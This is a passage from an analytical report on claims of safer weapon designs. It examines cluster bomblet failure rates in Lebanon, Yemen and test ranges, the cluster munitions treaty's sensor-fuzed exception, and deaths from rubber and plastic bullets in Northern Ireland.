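Britain circulated a draft that would have banned only cluster munitions whose bomblets lacked a "fail-safe mechanism", regardless of how well the mechanism worked. In the separate CCW talks, Germany proposed an immediate end to the use of bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1 percent or more. Other proposals combined a self-destruct fuze with a maximum failure rate, such as 1 percent. Norway had adopted a 1 percent limit for its own stockpile in 2004, confident that its M85s complied. By 2007, Norway and Austria had suspended the use of their M85s and opposed any exemption.

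There was a decent case for the exemption. Even the weaker ban would have outlawed most of the world's stock, because armies held far more of the older bomblets than of the self-destructing kind. The redesign was also a serious attempt to solve the problem. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance programme in south Lebanon, told Inter Press Service that Israel had improved an American design and added the self-destruct mechanism in response to humanitarian concerns after the Kosovo war.

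The reason for setting the threshold at 1 percent is less clear. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action suspected that producers and armies had chosen it as the lowest rate they could reasonably achieve in tests. If so, it was not based on how many duds a village could tolerate.

### Counting duds in south Lebanon

King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern advised Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines and bomblets. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading the campaign for a treaty, so the study was not neutral in origin. But the Norwegian army also owned 53,000 shells filled with self-destructing bomblets, 40 percent of its artillery ammunition, so a bad result was expensive for the government.

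Israel had not disclosed where it fired M85s or how many, so the researchers had to work out both through fieldwork. They started from 107 strike locations where clearance teams had reported either the M85 or a near-identical Israeli bomblet without a self-destruct mechanism. They confirmed 19 of these as M85 sites and analysed six in detail. At four of the six, a specially trained team searched the surface and then used detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres.

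The team worked out how many bomblets had fallen by counting shells. Each shell leaves a base section, a metal plate and an empty casing, which lands beyond the bomblets and makes a distinct crater. Each shell carried 49 bomblets, so the team multiplied the number of shells by 49, then divided the number of duds by that total to get the failure rate. Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure.

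| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together the three sites had 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or 10.7 percent. A failure rate of 1 percent would have left about four. At the other three sites the researchers could not establish the number of shells, but the duds lay too close together for a 1 percent rate to be plausible. One of these sites had about 20 duds in a square 50 metres across, which at a 1 percent rate would have taken some 40 shells fired at the same spot.

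In most cases of doubt, the researchers chose the assumption that gave the bomblet a lower dud rate. At CBU 804 they assumed four shells, although three was more likely and would have raised the rate to about 13 percent. They also left out three duds that the Lebanese army said it had destroyed there, because nobody could confirm where these had been. At CBU 601 Alpha they excluded three shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened, along with the 43 duds these had left. Including them would have raised the rate for the whole site to 25 percent. Excluding them makes sense in a study of the bomblet's own reliability, but the farmer who owns the land has to deal with all 49 duds.

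One bias would instead make the dud rate look too high. As King and colleagues acknowledge, clearance teams heard about a strike only if it had left duds, so any shells that worked perfectly were missing from the list. This could matter a good deal if the true rate were 1 percent, because about 61 percent of shells would then leave no duds. But even if every strike had consisted of a single shell, leaving out the ones without duds would raise the apparent rate only to about 2.6 percent, well short of 10 percent.

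The failure rate probably varied from place to place. The charity MAG estimated 1.5 to 3 percent at another M85 site after a brief visit, and warned that a proper search would find more duds. Clark put the M85's real failure rate at 5 to 10 percent, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon*. King and colleagues did not try to calculate a national average. Clark's range is probably safer for that purpose, and it is still at least five times the advertised rate.

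The earlier evidence from Iraq is weaker but consistent. British forces fired 102,802 M85s there, mostly around Basra, assuming that 0.74 percent would fail. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian military specialist who surveyed the area, recalled that two or three duds per shell were normal and that there were sometimes four, which implies a failure rate of 4 to 8 percent. Human Rights Watch concluded that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British troops into taking less care with the weapon. This is a rare wartime report of less careful use offsetting a safety improvement, though Human Rights Watch opposes cluster munitions and did not report that troops fired more shells as a result.

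### Results on the test range

Norway tested its own M85s in the autumn of 2006 at Hjerkinn, a test range in the mountains where sensors record the time and place of every explosion. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 (1.11 percent) failed. The trial was one of the largest and most carefully measured of its kind, yet its failure rate was only about a tenth of the rate at the Lebanese sites.

The ground at Hjerkinn is flat, hard gravel, which is close to ideal for a fuze that fires on impact. The main fuze worked almost every time, and the self-destruct backup caused only 26 of the 9,304 explosions. Another nine bomblets armed, but neither fuze set them off. So the trial tested the self-destruct mechanism just 35 times, and it failed in about a quarter of them. Without the backup, 1.38 percent of the bomblets would have failed instead of 1.11 percent. The other 95 duds had never armed, so the backup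 could not have set them off.

On soft or overgrown ground, more bomblets fail on impact, so the result depends much more on the self-destruct mechanism, which the trial had barely tested. But this can't fully explain the well-established gap between the trial results and those in Lebanon. King and colleagues describe the conditions there as favourable, with mostly hard ground, good weather and professional gunners who were not under fire. Age may have contributed, since the bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were about twice as old as the Norwegian ones, but the researchers doubted that it had much effect. Spin may also have contributed. At Hjerkinn the failure rate rose from 0.92 to 1.47 percent when the gunners used a stronger propellant charge, which makes the shell spin faster. Some Israeli guns can fire an even stronger charge, but nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charge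 the army used.

The tests also did not all show failure rates below 1 percent. The British figure of 0.74 percent came from acceptance trials in which 22 of 2,940 bomblets failed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. When Britain tested 8,575 more in Norway in 2005, 197 failed, or 2.3 percent. The Ministry of Defence combined the two sets of results and reported a failure rate of 1.9 percent.

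### Armed and unarmed duds

In February 2007 the manufacturer, Israel Military Industries, told an Australian Senate inquiry that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent. As with mines, this rate counts only the duds that have armed. The company compared it with rates of 20 to 40 percent for American bomblets, which evidently counted all failures.

King and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented trial in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of which have armed. The failure rate is 7 percent and the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 percent, so this bomblet would have passed Germany's proposed test.

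The manufacturer's figure of 0.06 percent looks doubtful even as a rate for hazardous duds alone, meaning those that have armed. To support it with 95 percent confidence, a test of 10,000 bomblets would have to produce no more than one armed dud. The Norwegian trial produced nine from slightly fewer than 10,000, and the British acceptance trials produced six from fewer than 3,000. In Lebanon about half of the M85 duds had armed, which puts the hazardous dud rate there at around 5 percent, some 80 times the manufacturer's figure.

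The other half, the unarmed duds, would be harmless if the definition were sound. Norway's defence researchers expected to confirm this when they tested unarmed duds from the 2006 trials, which had included a second type of bomblet, the German DM1383, as well as the M85. To imitate careless transport, they put 133 duds, one at a time, into cement mixers for up to half an hour. Thirty-two exploded, including 18 of the 93 M85s, and each explosion destroyed the mixer.

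Half an hour in a cement mixer is severe treatment, and four out of five M85s went through it without exploding. In a gentler test, which imitated someone throwing a dud at a wall, the researchers dropped the bomblets 12 metres onto a steel floor, and only 2.4 percent of the M85s exploded. So an unarmed dud is probably less dangerous than an armed one, but there are often many more unarmed duds. Eighteen M85s exploded in the mixers, twice as many as the nine armed duds from the same trial, and a hazardous dud rate would have counted only those nine.

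The redesign also makes armed duds harder to deal with. Disposal teams can often make an older bomblet safe by pushing its slide back in by hand. The M85's slide locks once it has moved across, and the bomblet has two fuzes that might go off instead of one.

### How much the backup helped

The M85 failed much less often than the older American bomblets that made up most of the Israeli barrage. The UN's mine action centre in south Lebanon put the average failure rate for all types at 25 percent, and found rates of up to 70 percent in some places. Israel replied that the figure was under 10 percent. But King and colleagues could not say how much of the M85's lower failure rate came from its self-destruct fuze, because the M85 was also newer and better made than many other bomblets and had probably spent fewer years in storage.

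The best available comparison for the M85 is a near twin with the same body but a different fuze and no self-destruct mechanism. The UN centre commonly found a failure rate of 15 percent for that type, against 5 to 10 percent for the M85. If the self-destruct mechanism accounts for the whole difference, it removed between a third and two-thirds of the duds. These are rough figures from clearance work, and the two fuzes may differ in other ways that affect the failure rate. Still, a reduction of about half is a real improvement, and roughly what one might expect, since the mechanism cannot destroy a bomblet that never arms.

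### Four million bomblets

The UN centre estimated that Israel fired between 2.6 and 4 million bomblets into south Lebanon, 90 percent of them in the last three days of the war. The centre reached this rough estimate by taking a press report of 160,000 artillery shells, assuming that 10 to 20 percent of them carried bomblets, and adding 1,800 rockets with 644 bomblets each. Soldiers told Human Rights Watch about another 1,000 rockets, which would raise the range to between 3.2 and 4.6 million.

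If 1 percent of 4 million bomblets had failed, they would still have left 40,000 duds, or about one for every 1,000 square metres of the roughly 39 square kilometres that deminers confirmed as contaminated. At the UN centre's estimated failure rate of 25 percent, there would have been a million duds. That number may be too high, because clearance teams had destroyed about 140,000 by January 2008, though many were still in the ground.

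In the first year after the ceasefire, duds killed or injured 219 civilians, about 35 percent of them children, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition (2007). Thirteen were killed or injured on the first day, as people returned to their homes. Clearance work killed or injured another 32 people. By January 2008 the civilian total was 239 in one Lebanese register and 192 in the UN centre's list. Human Rights Watch's *Civilian Harm* describes families moving rubble with bomblets hidden in it and children picking up bomblets that looked to them like soda cans or perfume bottles. It also describes farmers who could not afford to lose the harvest going back to olive groves they knew were contaminated.

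Most of these casualties probably came from other bomblet types. Of the duds that clearance teams had destroyed by January 2008, 41 percent were M77s, 33 percent were M42s or M46s, and 20 percent were BLU-63s, a Vietnam-era design. The two versions of the M85 together made up 5 percent. These are counts of duds, though, and Human Rights Watch gives no breakdown of casualties by type. The M85 certainly killed some people, including a woman in the village of Aynata who died in April 2007 when she disturbed one buried in her garden. A team had already cleared M85s from the surface there.

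If casualties had fallen in proportion to duds, a true failure rate of 1 percent would have cut the 239 civilian casualties to about 10, and the M85's actual 10 percent would have cut them to about 96. The objection that 1 percent is still too many is therefore stronger when applied to land use than to casualties, because somebody would still have had to search every grove before it was safe to farm.

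Defenders of cluster munitions also point out that all weapons leave duds. Norwegian People's Aid responds by comparing two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If 10 percent of the warheads and bomblets failed, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave 50 duds and 500 bomblet missiles would leave 47,500. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is between equal numbers of missiles. An army that gave up the bomblets might need more missiles to attack the same targets, though surely not 950 times as many.

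The Israeli army seems to have doubted the advertised failure rates. The manufacturer claimed that 5 percent of M77s would fail, but soldiers told Human Rights Watch that they were trained to assume 15 percent. An Israeli officer also described a regulation against firing cluster munitions at ground the army planned to enter.

### The 1 percent standard in American policy

The 2008 treaty did not exempt bomblets merely for having a self-destruct fuze or a low failure rate, although it allowed a few sensor-guided weapons. The United States did not join and instead adopted the 1 percent limit on failure rates as its own policy. Its forces were to stop using cluster munitions with a higher failure rate by 2019, while it developed replacements.

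The replacements were slow to arrive. In 2017, as the deadline approached, the first Trump administration let commanders keep using the older types until there were enough safer ones in stock. Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) describes the result as an indefinite delay. By 2017, the promise of a safer version had served as the alternative to a ban for nine years.

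In 2023 President Biden approved a series of transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. The Pentagon said that the first shells had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 percent. *M85 study revisited*, by Østern, reports that they carried M42 and M46 bomblets, which have no self-destruct fuze. Two earlier US government studies had found test failure rates of 3 and 14 percent for these types. The Pentagon may have selected better batches, but the M85's record is a reason to expect a higher failure rate in the field than in any test. Østern also notes that Ukraine could easily have the soft, overgrown ground on which bomblets fail most often.

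Nobody has been able to check the failure rate in Ukraine. Mine Action Review's *Clearing Cluster Munition Remnants 2026* (2026) calls the country's contamination heavy but gives no reliable estimate of it, and records only 397 bomblets destroyed there during survey and clearance in 2025. Both armies have fired several types over the same ground, so even a full count of duds would not give a failure rate without firing records.

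In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), the German summary of the campaign coalition's annual survey. One of the companies involved is in Bulgaria, a party to the treaty. The survey found no evidence of new cluster munition production in the United States, so these are presumably from old stock.

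### A new shell and a withdrawal

The United States has started buying a new, safer version. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a $210 million contract with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for an artillery shell called the XM1208, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). The shell descends from one that Israel Military Industries developed after the criticism of the 2006 war. The Army wants it to have a failure rate below 1 percent and says it has passed all required tests.

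In design, this is a bigger change than the M85 was. Each shell holds nine bomblets instead of 49, and they explode in the air, so soft ground should matter less. Even if they failed as often as the M85 did in Lebanon, each shell would leave about one dud on average, compared with about five from an M85 shell. But there are no public data on how the new bomblets perform in the field, although photographs suggest that Israel has already used the shell in Lebanon. The total number of duds would also depend on how many shells were fired. The US Army has asked for bids from manufacturers able to make at least 30,000 a year, according to Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine. Firing 30,000 shells would leave 2,700 duds if 1 percent of the bomblets failed and 27,000 if 10 percent did.

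Lithuania used the prospect of such weapons to justify leaving the treaty. In its notice of withdrawal, dated September 2024, it cited "significant advancements" in cluster munitions, including better self-destruct features, and said it was committed to adopting them. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, making Lithuania the first state to leave.

Norwegian People's Aid responded by re-releasing its 2007 study, *M85*, in September 2025. In an attached notice, the organization's secretary general, Raymond Johansen, denied that anyone could make a bomblet with a 1 percent failure rate in combat, and wrote that no new design on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. A good deal of evidence supports the first claim for small mechanical bomblets like the M85. The claim is less certain for a shell like the XM1208, which avoids some of the M85's problems by carrying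 fewer bomblets and exploding them above the ground. But Lithuania's position is weaker, because it gave up a working ban on the basis of weapons whose field performance nobody has published.

The ban's record can be compared with these promises. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that 42 member states have destroyed all their declared stocks, totaling 179 million bomblets, and that no member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions after joining. As with mines, the main users are outside the treaty. Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran and Thailand have used them since the start of 2025.

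### Harm that a better fuze cannot prevent

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87 percent of those whose status was recorded were civilians. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, all in Ukraine and Myanmar. Duds and other remnants caused the other 117. Perfectly reliable self-destruct fuzes on every bomblet ever made could have prevented at most those 117 casualties, or 11 percent of the total.

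Making every bomblet explode would also have made the attacks slightly worse. If a tenth of the bomblets fired in 2025 were duds, it would have caused about 11 percent more explosions and, very roughly, a hundred more casualties during the attacks. The benefit would have come in later years, to people who would otherwise have found the duds.

In March 2026, six months after the Pentagon signed its contract for the XM1208, Admiral Brad Cooper condemned Iran's use of cluster munitions against Israel. Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called them an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". He was objecting to the way they scatter explosives over a wide area, and changing the fuze does not prevent that.

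The shares of casualties caused by attacks and by duds vary greatly from year to year. Remnants caused 218 of the 360 casualties recorded in 2020, according to Scoop's *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs* (2021), and about three-quarters of all those documented since the 1960s. Attacks cause most of the recorded casualties during a large war, but duds go on causing them for decades afterwards. Farmers and children in Laos still die from bomblets dropped more than 50 years ago. South Lebanon in 2006 was an extreme case, because most people had fled or taken shelter before the heaviest strikes and then came home to the duds. In Ukraine, most of the harm from duds left by the 2025 attacks is still to come.

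The 2025 figures are also incomplete, and Handicap International warns in its summary that the true total is probably much higher because many casualties go unreported. Remnant casualties may be especially easy to miss in Ukraine, where much of the contaminated land lies near the front and a survivor may not know whether a mine or a bomblet caused the explosion. But for remnants to have caused as many casualties as attacks in 2025, the survey would have had to miss about seven out of every eight remnant casualties while counting every attack casualty. It is unlikely to have counted every attack casualty, since people under bombardment often cannot tell which weapon hit them either.

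## Sensor-guided cluster weapons and the exception written into the ban

The 2008 cluster munitions treaty is one ban that exempts a safer version of the weapon. It outlaws the M85 and other bomblets whose only added safeguard is a self-destruct fuze, but permits a small class of weapons whose submunitions search for a vehicle before they explode. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014), armies introduced these sensor-fuzed submunitions to improve accuracy and leave fewer duds. The redesign therefore also addresses the scattering of explosives over a wide area, which a better self-destruct fuze cannot fix.

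### How a submunition searches for a vehicle

The best-documented example is the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb the American company Textron made for the US Air Force. The steps below draw on the Open Source Munitions Portal and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*.

1. The bomb opens in mid-air and releases ten canisters, which come down on parachutes.
2. A rocket motor lifts each canister again, and the canister throws out four disc-shaped warheads called skeets.
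3. Each skeet scans the ground with a laser and an infrared sensor for the shape and heat of a vehicle.
4. If it detects one, it explodes in the air and drives a jet of metal down into the target.
5. If it detects nothing, it explodes at a preset time.

If the timed explosion fails, the skeet is supposed to deactivate itself. Truthout's *Meet the US Firm Whose Internationally Banned Cluster Bombs Are Killing Civilians* quotes an information sheet in which Textron promised "a clean battlefield".

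The German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS apply the same idea to artillery shells, with two submunitions in each shell.

### The five conditions

Article 2(2)(c) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon from the ban only if it meets all five of the article's conditions.

| Condition | Reason | M85 shell | CBU-105 bomb | SMArt 155 and BONUS shells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Limits the area hit and the number of duds | 49 | 40 | 2 |
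| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Rules out small bomblets that fit in by the dozen | 0.3 kg | 3.4 kg | Yes |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Stops the weapon from saturating an area | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | Destroys a submunition that finds no target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | Disables one that fails to destroy itself | No | Yes | Yes |

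The limit on the number of submunitions probably does the most to reduce later harm. *The Humanitarian Impact of Cluster Munitions* (2008), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned that even a 1 percent failure rate is dangerous when armies use submunitions by the million. If the submunitions in BONUS shells failed about 10 percent of the time, as M85s did in Lebanon, five shells would leave one dud on average, compared with about 25 from five M85 shells. An inspector can also check the limit by opening a shell and counting the submunitions, but can't check a failure rate that way.

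The CBU-105 meets the last three conditions and fails the first two. It carries 40 skeets, and the arms specialist Jenzen-Jones puts the weight of each at 3.4 kilograms, 600 grams below the minimum. Borrie (2009) recounts in *Unacceptable Harm* that Textron argued its weapon avoided the humanitarian problems of cluster munitions and should not count as one. The company had a point, since the skeets had the same kinds of safety feature as the European submunitions. The main difference was that one bomb released twenty times as many submunitions as one shell.

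### Reversing the burden of proof

At the first treaty conference, in Oslo in February 2007, 46 states promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Several European governments took this to mean that they would ban the bad types and keep the rest. Britain coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the ones it was ready to give up. Under that approach a weapon stays legal until somebody proves that it does too much harm, which is hard to do when armies keep their firing records secret.

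Campaigners wanted negotiators to ban the whole category first and then consider exclusions. Thomas Nash, who coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition, told the organising governments in October 2007 that states seeking exceptions would then need better evidence. The draft text for the Vienna conference that December followed this order. It covered every munition that releases explosive submunitions, then left three blank lettered lines for exclusions.

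Governments that wanted to keep a weapon now had to argue for adding it to the list, and many were badly prepared. At a Red Cross meeting earlier that year, experts had asked a Swiss official why Switzerland was so confident in its M85s. The official eventually admitted it was because the munitions were assembled in Switzerland. The study of M85 duds in Lebanon, presented in Vienna, then ruled out the M85, which had been the leading candidate for an exception.

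At the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, Don MacKay, New Zealand's disarmament ambassador, went through the proposed exclusions with the Red Cross and campaigners present. Some governments wanted to exempt any weapon with few submunitions, while others wanted to exempt any with a self-destruct fuze, a sensor or a launcher that fires directly at its target. MacKay's draft required an exempt weapon to have all of four features, and Norway later secured the weight limit. The resulting rule outlawed Britain's M85s as well as Spanish and Swedish bomblets with electronic fail-safes.

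However, MacKay told Borrie before the conference that he would also press delegations that opposed all exceptions, with questions such as "Can you point to problems that have arisen from this weapon?" They could have pointed to many problems with the M85, but to none with SMArt 155 and BONUS, which had little or no combat record. The lack of field evidence, which counted against other weapons, therefore partly helped the case for these two.

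National interests also shaped the exception. France and Norway wanted to keep BONUS legal, and a French review had concluded that it could partly replace older cluster munitions. France also wanted an upper weight limit that would exclude its runway-attack weapon, the APACHE, from the definition. The treaty therefore covers only submunitions under 20 kilograms. Borrie, whose history Norway funded, presents the French-Norwegian contacts as a source of trust that helped the treaty succeed. Those contacts also help explain why the exception fits weapons that European armies already had or planned to buy.

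Many campaigners had come to Dublin under the slogan "No exceptions, no delays and no loopholes", and they were angry that their own negotiators were welcoming an exception. Richard Moyes of Landmine Action and his colleagues thought that if they refused to discuss exclusions, governments that wanted wider ones would write the text. They also pointed to the opening words of the clause, which give its purpose as avoiding "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from duds. On their reading, a weapon that met all five conditions and still caused such harm could be illegal.

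That reading is arguable, but the opening words could also only explain the list that follows. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) keeps the five conditions and drops the opening words. Because the remaining conditions are purely technical, a weapon that meets them is legal however badly it performs.

### The CBU-105 in Iraq and Yemen

The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon was the main American answer to the demand for a reliable cluster munition. US rules from 2008 allowed exports only if no more than 1 percent of submunitions remained unexploded "after arming". Buyers also had to promise not to use the weapons where civilians were known to be present. In 2011 the Pentagon's export agency stated that the CBU-105 was the only cluster munition that met the reliability standard.

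AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003) reported that US forces first used the CBU-105 on 1 April 2003, when B-52 bombers dropped six on an Iraqi tank column. The weapon was designed for that kind of target. Human Rights Watch's *Yemen Cluster Munitions Wounding Civilians* (2016) refers to "multiple failures" in Iraq that cast doubt on the claimed reliability. Without a count, this is weak evidence, because six bombs contain 240 skeets and even a 1 percent failure rate would leave two or three duds.

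The evidence from Yemen is better. In 2013 the Pentagon agreed a contract to supply Saudi Arabia with 1,300 CBU-105 bombs. Saudi Arabia led a coalition of Arab states against the Houthi movement from March 2015, and Human Rights Watch's *Yemen Saudis Using US Cluster Munitions* (2016) reported at least six CBU-105 attacks by the coalition in less than a year.

| Date | Place | Reported injured | Unexploded skeets |
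|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2015 | Al-Shaaf | None recorded | None recorded |
| 27 April 2015 | Al-Amar | 2 or 3 | At least 4 |
| 21 May 2015 | Sanhan | 10 | At least 20 |
| 29 June 2015 | Harf Sofian | None recorded | None recorded |
| 12 December 2015 | Al-Hayma | 3 | None recorded |
| 15 February 2016 | Amran | None | 9 |

The figure of 20 at Sanhan comes from one guard, who went back a week after the attack. The Amran figure is firmer because workers at a cement factory photographed one canister with all four skeets still attached, two canisters with two each, and a loose skeet on the ground. At a failure rate of 1 percent, those nine duds would imply that about 900 skeets, or more than 22 bombs, were dropped on one quarry. One witness's account suggests there was a single bomb, in which case nearly a quarter of its skeets failed.

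Skeets do not fail independently, though. A malfunctioning canister can leave four duds at once, so a few bad canisters can produce a high failure rate at one site. As in Lebanon, attacks that left duds are also more likely to be discovered. For both reasons, it would be unwise to calculate a failure rate for Yemen as a whole, but even allowing for these biases, the duds found there are hard to reconcile with a claim of 99 percent reliability. Textron's bomb might still have technically met the US standard, because the standard counted only failures after arming, and a skeet that never leaves its canister may never arm.

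The injuries at Al-Hayma had a different cause. Villagers watched the wind carry parachutes towards their homes from a port about 1.5 kilometres away, where the coalition was bombing. The CBU-105 corrects its flight for wind, but its canisters drift once they are on their parachutes. Skeets exploded against and around the houses, injuring a four-year-old girl, her mother and a 15-year-old boy. Doctors had to amputate the mother's lower right leg. These skeets may well have worked as designed, since a skeet that finds no armoured vehicle is supposed to blow itself up. As with self-destructing mines, the mechanism that prevents duds can hurt people nearby.

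A Textron spokesman said the weapons were "not intended to target human beings at all" and were made to attack armoured vehicles. Human Rights Watch found no sign of armoured vehicles at any of the Yemeni strike sites it documented. The sensor also cannot tell who is inside a vehicle. Residents described a cluster munition attack on a military truck with a family inside. The attack may have involved the CBU-105, but nobody has confirmed this.

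Still, the CBU-105 attacks caused fewer casualties than attacks with older weapons in the same war. Accounts of the six attacks record about 15 people injured, at least five of them civilians, but no deaths and no later injuries from unexploded skeets. Human Rights Watch reported that a series of attacks with cluster munition rockets in Hajja governorate killed at least 13 people and injured 25, three of them after the attacks. Nobody knows how many weapons the coalition used in either group of attacks, so the comparison can't show how much safer one CBU-105 is than one rocket.

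### SMArt 155 and BONUS in Ukraine

None of the failures in Yemen involved a weapon that the treaty permits. SMArt 155 and BONUS have been used in combat in Ukraine, but there seems to be no published count of the shells fired, the submunitions that failed or the people they hurt.

This lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Near the front, a wounded civilian would have trouble telling a sensor-fuzed submunition from other artillery fire. A survey of cluster munition casualties could also leave these shells out, because the treaty does not count them as cluster munitions. As a hypothetical example, if gunners had fired 10,000 of the shells, each carrying two submunitions, and 10 percent of the submunitions had failed, the 2,000 duds would be easy to miss along so long a front.

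The absence of casualty reports makes a disaster on the scale of south Lebanon unlikely. The same 10,000 shells loaded with M85s would have left about 49,000 duds, which people would surely have noticed. But the sensor-guided shells carry so few submunitions that they would leave far fewer duds even if their electronics worked badly. The absence of reports also does not establish whether the sensors reliably distinguish a tank from a tractor or a bus.

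### Whether the exception has invited abuse

There is little sign so far that states have stretched the exception to cover ordinary cluster munitions, as opponents of any exception feared. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) reports no use or alleged use of cluster munitions by any member since states adopted the treaty. All 17 countries that still produce them or reserve the right to do so are outside the treaty. A member that passed off ordinary bomblets as exempt weapons would risk discovery as soon as somebody photographed the remains, because the number and weight of the submunitions would show that they were not exempt.

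Lithuania's withdrawal also suggests that the limits are firm, since the country left the treaty to get newer cluster munitions instead of claiming that they qualified for the exception. The treaty has had some influence on states that never joined. The United Arab Emirates had bought CBU-105s and was fighting in Yemen, but one of its diplomats said in 2016 that it was not using them there because the convention banned them.

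The exception also ensures that the safer version replaces the old one, because treaty members have to give up their other cluster munitions. The United States, which is not a member, kept its older types.

It is hard to say whether the exception brought in states that would otherwise have refused to join the ban. France, Germany and Sweden all had a stake in sensor-fuzed shells, and all three joined. Germany had already announced that it would replace its traditional cluster munitions with sensor-fuzed weapons, so a total ban would have prohibited the planned replacements. But public pressure was strong in 2008, and some of these governments might have accepted a total ban. Finland stayed out despite the exception.

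Any abuse may come through another clause in the treaty, which exempts munitions designed exclusively for air defence. The clause was included at Britain's insistence, which Borrie calls "baffling". It sets no limit on the number or weight of the submunitions and requires no self-destruct mechanism.

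## Rubber bullets, plastic bullets and their successors

Making rubber and plastic bullets safer means reducing the harm they do when fired, because they leave no duds behind. They are kinetic impact projectiles, solid rounds meant to stop people by hitting them hard without killing them. The British army and the police in Northern Ireland fired about 125,000 of them between 1970 and 1998, mostly during the Troubles. The government has replaced the design three times, each time promising less serious injuries. The first replacement killed more people per round fired than the original. Nobody is known to have died from the two latest designs, but the deaths had stopped 12 years before the first of them was introduced.

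### Four designs

Rubber bullets came into use in 1970 as an alternative to firing live ammunition at people throwing stones and petrol bombs. They were supposed to bounce off the ground and strike at about knee level, according to The Irish Times' *17 killed during 'Troubles' by plastic or rubber bullets*. British Irish Rights Watch, a campaign group that opposes the weapon, wrote in *Plastic Bullets* (2005) that rubber bullets tumbled in flight and ricocheted unpredictably.

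According to the Irish prime minister's office (Department of the Taoiseach, 1981), troops first fired the harder plastic bullet in February 1973, and it had fully replaced the rubber bullet by 1975. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Baton Rounds* (2003) covers the later history. The Omega Foundation, which researches police and military equipment, carried out the study.

| Design | In use | Weight | Main change | Claimed advantage |
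|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber bullet | 1970–1975 | 149 g | | Less lethal than live rounds |
| Plastic bullet | 1973–2001 | 135 g | Shorter and much harder | More accurate, less lethal |
| L21A1 | 2001–2005 | 98 g | Lighter and faster, with an optical sight on the gun | Accurate enough to avoid the head and chest |
| Attenuating energy projectile (AEP) | From 2005 | About 98 g | Air pocket in the nose that collapses on impact | Less severe head injuries |

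The L21A1 was in one respect more dangerous than the bullet it replaced. At 20 metres both carried about 245 joules, but the L21A1 delivered that energy to 284 square millimetres of the body instead of 755. The Omega Foundation concluded that it was 2.5 times as likely to penetrate the skin, but that figure is a ratio of energy per unit of area, not an observed rate of penetration. The government's medical advisers expected somewhat worse brain injuries, a risk that a bullet striking the skull head-on would stay lodged there, and more ricochets.

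The safety claim depended on accuracy, because the bullet would do more damage to a head but was expected to hit fewer heads. In tests, an officer in riot clothing had to hit a target 40 by 60 centimetres with 85 percent of shots. In real disturbances, the police hit someone with about 70 percent of their shots in 2001 and 67 percent in 2002. Northern Ireland's Police Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the police, calculated a rate of 78 percent. As with cluster bomblets, the bullets performed worse in use than in tests, although the gap was much smaller.

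The official claims for the AEP were more modest. The medical advisers expected fewer and less severe skull fractures, but warned that their models were too limited for a confident estimate of the benefit to patients. They claimed no improvement for hits to the chest.

### Seventeen deaths

Most counts give 17 deaths, three from rubber bullets and 14 from plastic ones. Melaugh's *List of People Killed by 'Rubber' and 'Plastic' Bullets* names all of them. Eight were children aged 10 to 15. The first to die was Francis Rowntree, aged 11, in April 1972, and the last was Seamus Duffy, aged 15, in August 1989.

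In 1998, ministers gave a total of 16 deaths from rubber and plastic bullets, according to *Plastic and Rubber Bullets* in Hansard, the official record of the British parliament. Declassified UK, an investigative news site, also counts 16 and adds a seventeenth person, who died from a fall after a bullet hit him. This is evidently Thomas Friel, who died in 1973 aged 21. A coroner has since ruled that a rubber bullet struck Friel and that the fatal injury came when his head hit the ground, according to The Irish News' *PSNI use of plastic bullets more than doubles in a year*. It seems reasonable to count him, since the bullet caused his fall.

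By November 1998 the security forces had fired 55,834 rubber bullets and 68,995 plastic ones, with one death for every 18,611 rubber bullets and one for every 4,928 plastic bullets. British Irish Rights Watch calls the plastic bullet more than four times as deadly, but the ratio in its own figures is 3.8. Without Friel the gap would be wider. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If both types had been equally deadly, the probability of rubber bullets causing three or fewer of the 17 deaths would be about 2 percent.

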